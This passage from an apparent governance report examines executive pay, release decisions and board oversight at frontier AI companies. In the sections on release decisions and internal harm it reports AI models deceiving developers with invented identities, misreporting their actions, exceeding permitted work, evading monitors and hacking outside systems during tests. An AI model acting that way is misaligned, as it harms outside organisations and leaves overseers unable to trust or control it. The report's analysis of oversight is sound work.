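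Microsoft's board gave its chief executive, Satya Nadella, 140% out of a possible 200% for security, so he received $1.05 million for that part of his bonus. Microsoft explained the score partly by citing work equivalent to that of 34,000 full-time engineers and "quantifiable progress" in six areas of security, but it gave no figures for that progress. It published the target, maximum and result for revenue and profit, so shareholders can check the financial part of the bonus but not the security score.

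The score also covered too short a period. In July 2025, weeks after the bonus year ended, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. Researchers had demonstrated some of the flaws that May. Annual bonuses are set before the board can see which of the year's decisions cause trouble later. A share award that takes three years to vest could give the board time to find out.

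Microsoft's share award did not include security. Nadella's award depended on sales growth in cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large American companies. Moving from the middle of that ranking to the top fifth would increase the award by half, adding $25 million at target, about 24 times what he received for security.

Nadella's pay fell about 6% the next year, to $90.6 million. Constantin reports in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (2026) that weaker Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus.

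### Boeing before and after the door plug

Boeing paid Dennis Muilenburg about $13 million in performance bonuses for 2018, the year of the Lion Air crash. A 2022 settlement with shareholders committed the board to keep considering safety when it set top executives' pay. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a 737 MAX, and Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, gave up his 2023 bonus, which had a target of $2.8 million.

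Calhoun's reported pay for 2023 was still $32.8 million, up from $22.6 million, because Boeing had awarded most of it in shares before the accident. The board also cut his next share award by about 22%, in line with the fall in the share price. Without the cut, he would have received more shares for the same money and profited more from any recovery.

Boeing made a larger change to bonuses below executive level. In its commercial aircraft division, 75% of the annual bonus for managers and other non-union staff had depended on financial results. From 2024, 60% depended on safety and quality. This weighting can change what a factory manager does when an aircraft is behind schedule, and managers have more direct control over missing bolts than over the share price. It also gives them more reason to hide faults, so the company needs inspectors whose own bonuses do not depend on the safety and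 quality results.

Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) reports that the company moved to a single bonus structure for all its divisions in 2025 and that 93% of the chief executive's target pay for that year was variable. Pay that varies with the share price or cash flow can rise after a year of poor safety, even though companies often present a high share of variable pay as a sign of accountability.

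### Facebook's social goals

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, changed the bonus plan for its nearly 36,000 employees. The old formula had six factors, including growth in users and sharing. Lev-Ram (2019), in *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress*, reported that progress on major social issues, such as misinformation and hate speech, became one of four new goals. The others were building new products, supporting businesses and communicating better.

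Facebook gave none of the goals a fixed weight and left a committee of directors to judge the results. Its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, admitted there was no easy formula for measuring progress. The company published figures such as the number of fake accounts it removed each day, but that number can rise either because the company is catching more of them or because people are creating more.

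An open-ended judgement gives staff no formula to manipulate and lets directors respond to problems nobody foresaw. But employees couldn't tell how much money depended on reducing hate speech, or whether success elsewhere would make up for failing at it. Dropping user growth from the formula may have mattered more than adding social issues, because it removed a reward for something that made the problem worse.

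The plan did not affect Mark Zuckerberg, who made the final decisions. He has long taken a salary of $1 and no bonus, and his wealth depends on his Meta shares.

### Tesla's award and founders' fortunes

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a share award that could bring Elon Musk about $1 trillion over ten years. To earn all of it, he must raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet goals for profit and products. The product goals include delivering a million robots and putting a million driverless taxis into commercial use, but none of the award's milestones measures safety.

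Goodwin (2025), in *I advised Tesla's Special Committee on Elon Musk's historic incentive compensation package*, defends the award on the grounds that Musk gets nothing if he misses the milestones, Tesla must sustain its market value, and he may have to wait up to ten years for the shares. The long wait encourages some caution, because a series of fatal robotaxi crashes would probably reduce Tesla's value. But the award gives Musk only as much reason to care about crashes as shareholders have. Goodwin considers this a strength, writing that "Elon wins ONLY if Tesla shareholders win", but it is a weakness for safety because crashes can harm pedestrians without any financial loss to Musk or the shareholders.

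Tesla could have made Musk's reward for expanding its robotaxi fleet depend on safety without changing the rest of the award. A robotaxi might count towards the target of one million only if the fleet's rate of serious crashes, as checked by an outside body, stayed below an agreed level.

Founders who already own large stakes are harder to influence through pay. Each of Anthropic's founders would keep shares worth roughly $4 billion after their planned gifts, so a 5% rise in the share price would make each of them about $200 million richer. No bonus will compete with that, and a board can't cancel shares a founder already owns. A founder could voluntarily put shares at risk, for example by placing a tenth of their stake in a trust that must give the shares to charity if an independent panel finds that the company broke its own safety rules.

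Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and earned only enough to pay for health insurance. A board has almost no pay to cancel for such an executive. Executives without shares may still want to beat competitors, so owning no shares doesn't prove that they will be cautious.

The documents a frontier AI company files for investors are a good place to start checking whether it rewards executives for safety. Meta describes its executives' bonus terms in a yearly statement to shareholders, and Anthropic must now do the same because it is a listed company. OpenAI isn't listed, and its nonprofit's tax returns mainly report how much its leaders are paid, not what they must achieve to earn it. A statement that directors "consider" safety is of little use unless it also gives the weight safety carries in the bonus, the result executives achieved and the amount they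 were paid for it.

### Pay for adopting AI

Companies that mention AI in their bonus plans mostly reward executives for using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review of about 2,500 American companies' 2026 filings by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer. Only 58 companies, or 2%, had AI in their executive incentive plans. About seven of those used a separate AI measure, and the others included AI in broader goals or in their assessment of individual executives.

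Most of the 58 rewarded adoption, building skills or transforming the business. A few mentioned governance. One company's goals for an executive included setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks, and a financial firm rewarded progress on AI governance and deployment as a single goal. When one goal covers both, an executive may earn the money by deploying quickly while governing badly.

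*AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish, gives examples of companies that tied part of executives' pay to AI goals. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20% of a long-term share award on exploring and using AI tools. Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, based 10% of its annual bonus on winning AI business, and Recursion Pharmaceuticals based about 17% on leading a "revolution" in AI-driven drug research. Each percentage is at least as large as the one Microsoft gave to security.

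In some cases AI goals have replaced social ones. Ralph Lauren planned to replace measures of citizenship and sustainability with measures of its executives' AI literacy, and an industrial company in Pearl Meyer's review replaced its environmental and social component with a 5% goal on AI adoption. Most of these companies buy AI systems rather than develop them, so their choices carry little direct risk of catastrophe. But these choices suggest that boards' main concern about AI is currently that executives might neglect to use it.

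Haggerty warns that a goal based on deployment can reward executives for installing tools that nobody uses. It can also reward them for installing untested tools, which a board could prevent by counting only tools that have passed a safety review.

### The case against non-financial targets

Much of the research on non-financial pay targets concerns environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as cutting emissions or workplace injuries. These goals spread quickly. *Corporate boards aren't ready for this shift in executive pay* (MacLellan, 2022) cites figures from the investor adviser Glass Lewis showing that 57% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 tied executive pay to ESG goals in 2021.

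Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the best-known case against the practice in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). They examined the pay plans of S&P 100 companies, about half of which used ESG measures, and made two main objections.

One problem with tying executives' pay to safety is that companies measure only a few of the outcomes that matter, and only for a few of the people they affect. Executives will concentrate on what the company measures and may neglect everything else, so the public can be worse off even if the measured results improve. If a frontier AI company paid executives bonuses for reducing offensive chatbot answers, they might move its best engineers to that work and away from keeping models inside their test environments.

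Their other objection is that executives may welcome ESG goals as a way to get paid when profits disappoint, because in almost every case outsiders could not tell whether the ESG part of the bonus was hard to earn. MacLellan quotes Tom Gosling of London Business School, who raised the same concern with a reporter and said the likely result was "more pay and not more ESG".

In *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett studied S&P 500 companies that set separate environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals for executives. Only about 2% of them missed all their ESG goals in a year, while about 22% missed all their financial ones. The ESG goals may have been too easy, but executives also have more control over whether staff finish a training programme than over whether a recession reduces sales, which could explain some of the difference.

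### What defenders reply

Defenders cite two studies of companies that adopted such targets. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that emissions fell and patents for environmental technology increased after S&P 500 companies adopted them. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023), which covered thousands of companies in 21 countries, also found better ESG results after adoption, but no improvement in financial performance.

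These studies can't settle the question, because nobody assigned the targets at random. A company that plans to close its coal plants may add an emissions target knowing that it will meet it. Emissions are also continuous and fairly easy to measure. The results give some support to rewarding executives for repairing faults on time, but they provide almost no evidence about whether pay incentives help prevent a disaster that may never occur.

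Executives' pay can affect safety even when it isn't tied to safety. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration had more product recalls when they paid their chief executives more in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options encourage risk-taking because their value rises with the share price but can't fall below zero. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily.

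Both findings are correlations, but they fit the arithmetic of the $50 million in shares. They suggest that a board worried about safety should examine its rewards for growth first. Replacing options with ordinary shares, or removing a bonus for meeting a launch date, may do more than adding a safety target. Microsoft doesn't give its top executives options, and says one reason is that options could encourage excessive risk-taking.

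Safety at one company is also a narrower subject than ESG, so Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection about neglected goals applies less to it. A board can cover the main hazards of an AI model with a manageable number of measures, whereas no bonus plan could cover the interests of every employee, supplier and neighbour. The company can meet their objection about secrecy more easily, by publishing the target, the result and the payment. If it refuses, outsiders have good reason to suspect the target was easy.

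### What banks learned about deferral

Banks have the longest experience of making executives wait for their pay. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. When both banks collapsed in 2008, the executives lost large sums on the shares they still held but kept what they had already taken out.

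Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that bank chiefs had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis and lost heavily, so they probably hadn't understood the danger. Banks whose chiefs had stronger incentives to serve shareholders did no better in the crisis, and possibly did worse. A penalty for being wrong will barely affect the decisions of executives who sincerely believe that a risk is small, so an AI executive who is certain that a model is harmless would accept almost any malus clause.

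Regulators nonetheless required banks to defer bonuses. Britain had the strictest rules, which from 2016 made the most senior bankers wait at least seven years to receive a bonus in full. In October 2025, Britain cut the minimum to four years, partly to help its banks compete for staff. AI companies compete even harder for talent, so a single company that made people wait seven years would probably lose some of them to rivals or have to pay more.

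Economists disagree about how well long deferral works even without that problem. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models how a bank's owners would respond to such rules. People value money less if they have to wait for it, so deferral makes it more expensive for the owners to reward careful risk management. In the model, moderate deferral can increase care, but very long deferral reduces it because the owners choose to pay for less of it. This result depends on the owners being free to set the rest of the contract. A board that wants more safety than the owners do could avoid the reduction by paying executives enough to keep them careful.

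In a 2018 Bank of England working paper, Qun Harris and colleagues tested bonus rules in a laboratory. Volunteers took less risk when they could lose a bonus after a bad outcome, but the effect weakened when they also had to reach a high performance target to earn the bonus. If people respond to real pay in the same way, adding malus to an award as demanding as Musk's would reduce risk-taking less than adding it to an ordinary one.

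Deferring executives' pay has worked best as a way for boards to keep the power to cancel it. Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank's independent directors cancelled $41 million of chief executive John Stumpf's unvested shares. They recovered another $28 million the following April, after an investigation. Because the shares had not vested, the directors could cancel them within days, but they acted only after a hostile Senate hearing, almost three years after a newspaper had exposed the sales practices.

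### Penalties that do not reward concealment

Directors might respond to delays in penalizing executives by making the penalties heavier and automatic. If the board always cancelled half of an executive's shares after a serious failure, nobody could argue about blame or quietly let the executive off. But executives would also have a strong reason to hide failures.

Suppose a chief executive with $50 million in shares learns of a serious incident that outsiders have not noticed. Reporting it would cost the executive $25 million. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the board would then cancel all the shares, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $15 million, which is $10 million less than reporting it.

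If the automatic penalty were $10 million instead, reporting a failure would be cheaper for the executive than hiding it. The smaller penalty would deter risky launches less, but the board could compensate with penalties for specific conduct, such as skipping a required test or ignoring an order to halt. Under a sensible contract, an executive would therefore lose a modest amount after any serious failure, much more for breaking a safety rule, and everything for concealment. Raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 60% would also make reporting cheaper than hiding, even with the $25 million penalty.

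If executives' shares vest after three years but safety failures often take five to appear, the board should make executives keep a large part of their shares for at least two more years, even if they leave the company. The company must put this requirement in the contract when it awards the shares, because it usually can't add conditions later without the executive's agreement.

The safety committee should decide whether an executive has broken a rule, rather than leaving that decision to the chief executive or the compensation committee alone. It should also approve the bonus terms of the head of safety and the internal auditors. If an AI company gives its head of safety a bonus for launching on time, that person has a financial reason to stop looking for problems. British and European bank rules already require that the pay of risk and compliance staff not depend on the results of the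 businesses they check.

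## Deciding whether a product is safe enough to release

Pay alone won't make executives turn down a launch like the $2 billion one, so the board also needs a say in whether to release a product. At the leading AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model. The published rules let directors intervene but don't require them to approve the release.

### From the conditions to the vote

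A sound decision starts with the company writing down, long before the release date, what the product must do to pass. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI may not release a model at either level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

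The danger levels are fairly specific, but the pass mark for the safeguards is not. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what figure it had required, if any. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Other safeguards lower the risk of a real attack, but a board should still set a pass mark for each safeguard before anyone sees the results.

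Next, the company tests the model and its safeguards, and outsiders should finish their own tests before it decides on release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and released it on 3 September. Twenty-five days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra had made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recounts that the model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

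Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so neither result establishes how it behaves in real use. But a director who had seen both results would have faced a harder decision than one who had seen only OpenAI's result. Outside results may arrive sooner in future. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November, in which four outside organisations work inside the company.

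Someone who gains nothing from the launch should then recommend whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, makes this recommendation. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and can make a decision without it. Under OpenAI's framework, the group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible", even though it may need to recommend stopping a launch. A head of safety could more easily recommend against a launch if the chief executive could not dismiss them without the consent of the board's safety committee.

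The executive in charge decides next, and should accept the remaining risk in writing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, requires the company to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A board can turn those conditions into reasons to withdraw the product. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Directors could have approved the release on condition that they would reconsider it if Astra ever evaded a monitor without being told to.

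The safety committee votes last. It should receive the original conditions, the results, the recommendation and the executive's decision at least a week before the vote. It should record its reasons whether it approves the release or refuses it. If the release later goes wrong, the record will show whether the directors misjudged the evidence or never saw it.

### Who decides at four companies

The main companies' published frameworks give directors a smaller role than this. The table covers the 2025 versions of OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood before its February 2026 rewrite.

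| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Where directors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Executives inform the board and the trust before going ahead, and the board approves changes to the policy |
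| Google DeepMind | Teams that write a safety case for the model | Internal councils of senior staff | No stated role |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A group of senior leaders | No stated role |

OpenAI's directors have the most formal authority, but under the company's safety framework a release goes ahead unless they act. The framework was written six months before the company's agreements with the attorneys general, which gave its safety committee legal power to halt a release. OpenAI could update the framework to reflect that power by making the committee's approval a step in the procedure for any model at the Critical level.

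Anthropic's executives had to tell directors before a release, which gave the directors time to object but no vote. The rewrite does not seem to have given them one, judging by law professor Kevin Frazier's comments in October. At Google DeepMind and Meta, directors may hear about a difficult decision only if an executive chooses to tell them. Alphabet's and Meta's boards could still step in under their general powers, but only if they knew there was a decision to make.

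### OpenAI's slowdown in August

Within eight weeks, OpenAI made several decisions about Astra and its successor that together form the fullest public record of a frontier AI company holding back its own models.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra is Critical for hacking, and pauses work on the model that lacks stricter security |
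| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI moved quickly at the start. Its staff reached their conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

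OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI had a strong reason to act anyway, because its models had just broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not name the person who made these decisions or mention the board in any of its announcements from August and early September. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had named. The safety committee may have asked for the pause, approved it or merely heard about it. Zico Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice requested delays, so he can't have been referring to Astra's pause.

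### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the work it had permission to do and the other whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

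Those two faults are especially worrying together, because a model that exceeds its permission and then misreports what it did is hard to catch. The decision was also bad for OpenAI's business. It became public the day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

The simplest explanation for withholding the model is that the tests worked and someone in charge accepted the result. Sceptics might suspect a publicity stunt, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, but Jackson points out that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The company also gave specific faults as its reason, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only in November.

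It is again unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but she may not have made it. No public evidence shows that the safety committee voted on it, or that directors stopped executives who wanted to go ahead. The case shows that OpenAI can refuse to release a finished model, but it provides little evidence about whether the board would overrule a chief executive who wanted to release one.

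### The pressure to proceed

Delaying a release costs a frontier AI company a lot of money. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, the company would lose about $570 million in revenue for each month of delay. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it grows very fast, which requires new models.

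The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. A company whose sales have levelled off has more reason to release its next model quickly, particularly if it hopes to sell shares to the public. A planned share sale can also make executives more cautious, because a serious accident just beforehand could ruin it. But the possibility of an accident usually influences a launch decision less than a known date for the share sale.

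Directors create some of the pressure to release when they approve the largest contracts. If a computing contract makes sense only when every model comes out on schedule, the board will find it harder to refuse a release. Before approving the contract, it should ask whether the company could still pay for it if the next model were six months late. Executives should not announce a release date, or promise one to a customer, until the safety committee has voted.

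### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It withdrew that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promised to delay a model if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

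The earlier policy required the board to approve changes, so directors presumably approved this one. They therefore had more formal power over whether to keep the promise than over any single release it governed. The new conditions also leave more to executives' judgement. An outsider can check whether a company has paused after a test result, but not whether its leaders sincerely believe they are in the lead.

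Critics raised the change in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to The Next Web, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns against. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The number of signatures shows how widely the criticism is shared among people who follow the subject, but it isn't evidence about what Anthropic's models can do.

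Axios reported that week that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had struggled to contain or control some of them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

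Directors can find out how many employees oppose a release and how much those employees know. Before each major release, the safety committee could have an outside firm run an anonymous survey asking everyone who worked on the model whether they would release it and why. If a third of them said no, that would not prove the model dangerous, but the committee should not vote until it understood their reasons.

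### Whether stopping alone only helps worse rivals

Anthropic's argument is partly right. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month anyway, a company that holds back its own model removes only part of the danger. It may also lose customers, researchers and influence over future rules.

Executives can't justify releasing a product just because a rival's is more dangerous. They also need to estimate how the release would change the total risk to the public. Suppose the rival's product has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the company's own safer product would add a separate 1%. Releasing it would raise the total risk from 2% to about 3%, unless the release also made the rival's product less dangerous. The rival's risk would have to fall to about 1% just to leave the public no worse off. That could happen if, for example, most of the rival's customers switched to the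 safer product, but executives should have to explain how it would happen.

The length of the delay matters too. Anthropic's case is strongest against stopping indefinitely. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and still went on to release what it called its most capable broadly deployed model. Many useful delays are similarly short, lasting just long enough to repair a safeguard or finish a test. A board deciding whether to wait six weeks should not base its decision on an argument about giving up the race.

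Almost any company can believe it is more careful than its rivals. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all believe this, each can use the others as its reason to continue. Directors should ask for an outside comparison of the companies' safeguards before they accept that a rival is less careful.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when it appeared. They had reason to, because it lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standards, even if the others always stay slightly above it. The conditions are still much better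 than an unwritten understanding that standards fall whenever a competitor gets ahead.

If stopping alone achieves too little, companies could agree to stop together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for AI companies and governments to pace development jointly. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

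A board can publish a promise to stop at a stated danger level if named rivals promise the same. The company gives up nothing if the rivals refuse. If they accept, its executives can no longer use those rivals as a reason to continue.

### Telling an exception from a weakened rule

Sometimes a company has a good reason to depart from its rules. A test may have measured the wrong thing, or the model may fix a flaw that endangers current users. The board needs to know whether it is approving one exception or lowering the standard for every later model.

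Timing is the most useful clue. If executives ask for a change after a model has failed, directors should assume that the failure prompted it until they hear a convincing alternative. They can also check which previously refused releases the new rule would have allowed. A justified exception covers one product, has an end date, adds a safeguard to make up for the missing one, and leaves the old rule in force for the next model. Anthropic's change in February had none of these features. The company openly replaced its rule, which is more honest than disguising the change as a series of exceptions, and the board had to judge it as a permanent reduction in what the company promised.

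Astra is a harder case. OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development, and some of Astra's training continued under stricter security. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. But OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

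In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted as an admission that the rules were out of date. The announcements of Astra's rating and release describe its new safeguards, but they don't mention a new version of the framework or a general standard for Critical models.

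The safeguards may well have been good enough, but OpenAI seems to have chosen them and judged them sufficient within about four weeks, while preparing the same model for sale. Its directors could have required a written Critical standard before any decision about Astra. If time was too short, they could have approved Astra as a one-off exception and required the standard before the next Critical model. The public record doesn't show whether they did either.

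### Harm before release

A veto over releases does not prevent harm from models that are still inside the company. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both came from models that OpenAI was running internally. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) carried a report that a Meta model still in development had hacked another organisation's system. An independent testing company had set up its test wrongly, which left the model able to reach the internet.

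Models can be more dangerous inside the company than after release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, a safety committee that examined only the public version could have been right to approve it and still not have prevented the attack.

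This also complicates the idea of keeping the most powerful models internal, which staff at both companies were debating, according to Axios. Doing so would prevent criminals from using the models as customers. But the company's own agents would still work on its code, security and next models, possibly for months before any outsider knew what they could do. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

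OpenAI has begun to add earlier checks. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI also sensibly expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company wants safety documents during training, which would be another early check, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

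Directors should take part in some of these earlier decisions. The model charter already requires the safety committee's approval before wide internal use of a model that has reached a danger threshold. The next table adds two earlier decision points for models that the company expects to reach such a threshold.

| Decision | What could go wrong | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Start or resume a very large training run | The model breaks out while it is still learning | Safety committee |
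| Connect the model to tools or the internet for the first time | It attacks an outside organisation during a test | Head of safety, who informs the committee |
| Let staff use it widely | Its agents weaken the company's own safeguards | Safety committee |
| Release it | Customers misuse it, or it acts without permission on their systems | Safety committee |

The committee would vote on perhaps three decisions for each major model, which is manageable with six to ten meetings a year. Tests that connect a model to tools happen too often for the committee to vote on each one, so the head of safety should approve each setup and the committee should check a sample. The same conditions must apply when an outside firm runs the tests, as the Meta case shows.

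A company can't write a full safety case for a model before training it, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. But the committee can still ask executives what they expect, how they will contain the model if it turns out to be more capable, and which result would make staff stop training. Training can then proceed to an agreed checkpoint, where the committee compares the model with the forecast. If the forecast was badly wrong, training should pause until the company has changed its safeguards to match what the model can do.

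## Disciplining and dismissing executives

An executive may eventually break these rules, for example by letting staff use a powerful model before the safety committee has voted. If the board's only sanction is to dismiss the chief executive, it will probably do nothing, because dismissal disrupts the whole company and most breaches don't justify it. Directors need milder sanctions they can use for a first breach, and they need to prepare for a dismissal long before they want one.

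### From a warning to dismissal

| Step | When it fits | Evidence | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded warning | A first breach that the executive reported promptly | The rule, what happened and the executive's written reply | A date on which the committee will check for a repeat |
| Repair plan with dates | A safeguard that keeps failing | Auditors' findings about the cause | Money, deadlines and a test of whether the repair worked |
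| Loss of authority over releases | Repeated breaches, or a serious one that the board suspects | Reasonable suspicion, if the loss is temporary | A deputy who can take over the same day |
| Loss of pay | A serious breach that the executive knew about or should have prevented | An independent finding, after hearing the executive | Contract terms that allow it |
| Dismissal | A lie to the board, a deliberate breach or the failure of milder steps | A full record that investigators have checked with first-hand witnesses | A successor, a public explanation and a plan for staff and investors |

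Directors can skip disciplinary steps when the misconduct is serious. An executive who forgot to report a failed test might deserve a warning, but one who told the committee that the test had passed should lose their job.

A board can suspend an executive's authority over releases on weaker evidence than it needs to cut the executive's pay, because a suspension protects the public while someone investigates. Thirty days is usually long enough for the investigation. A pay cut is a punishment, so the board should establish the facts first.

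Employment contracts can make it harder to discipline or dismiss executives. Many American chief executives can resign for "good reason" and collect severance pay if the board substantially reduces their duties, and a suspension could count as such a reduction. Contracts also tend to define "cause" for dismissal narrowly, as a serious crime or wilful misconduct, so a chief executive dismissed for neglecting safety may still receive a large payment. When hiring an executive, the board should specify in the contract that a safety suspension is not "good reason", and that misleading the board or knowingly breaking a safety rule is "cause".

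A recorded warning puts pressure on directors too. It proves that they knew about the problem, so if they fail to act on the next breach, shareholders can cite the warning as a red flag that the board ignored.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI. Three were insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who owned no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

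On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day and said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces what followed.

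| November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board announces the dismissal, makes chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns |
| Saturday 18 | Investors and staff press for Altman's return |
| Sunday 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch |
| Monday 20 | Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI laboratory there. Most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them |
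| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board |

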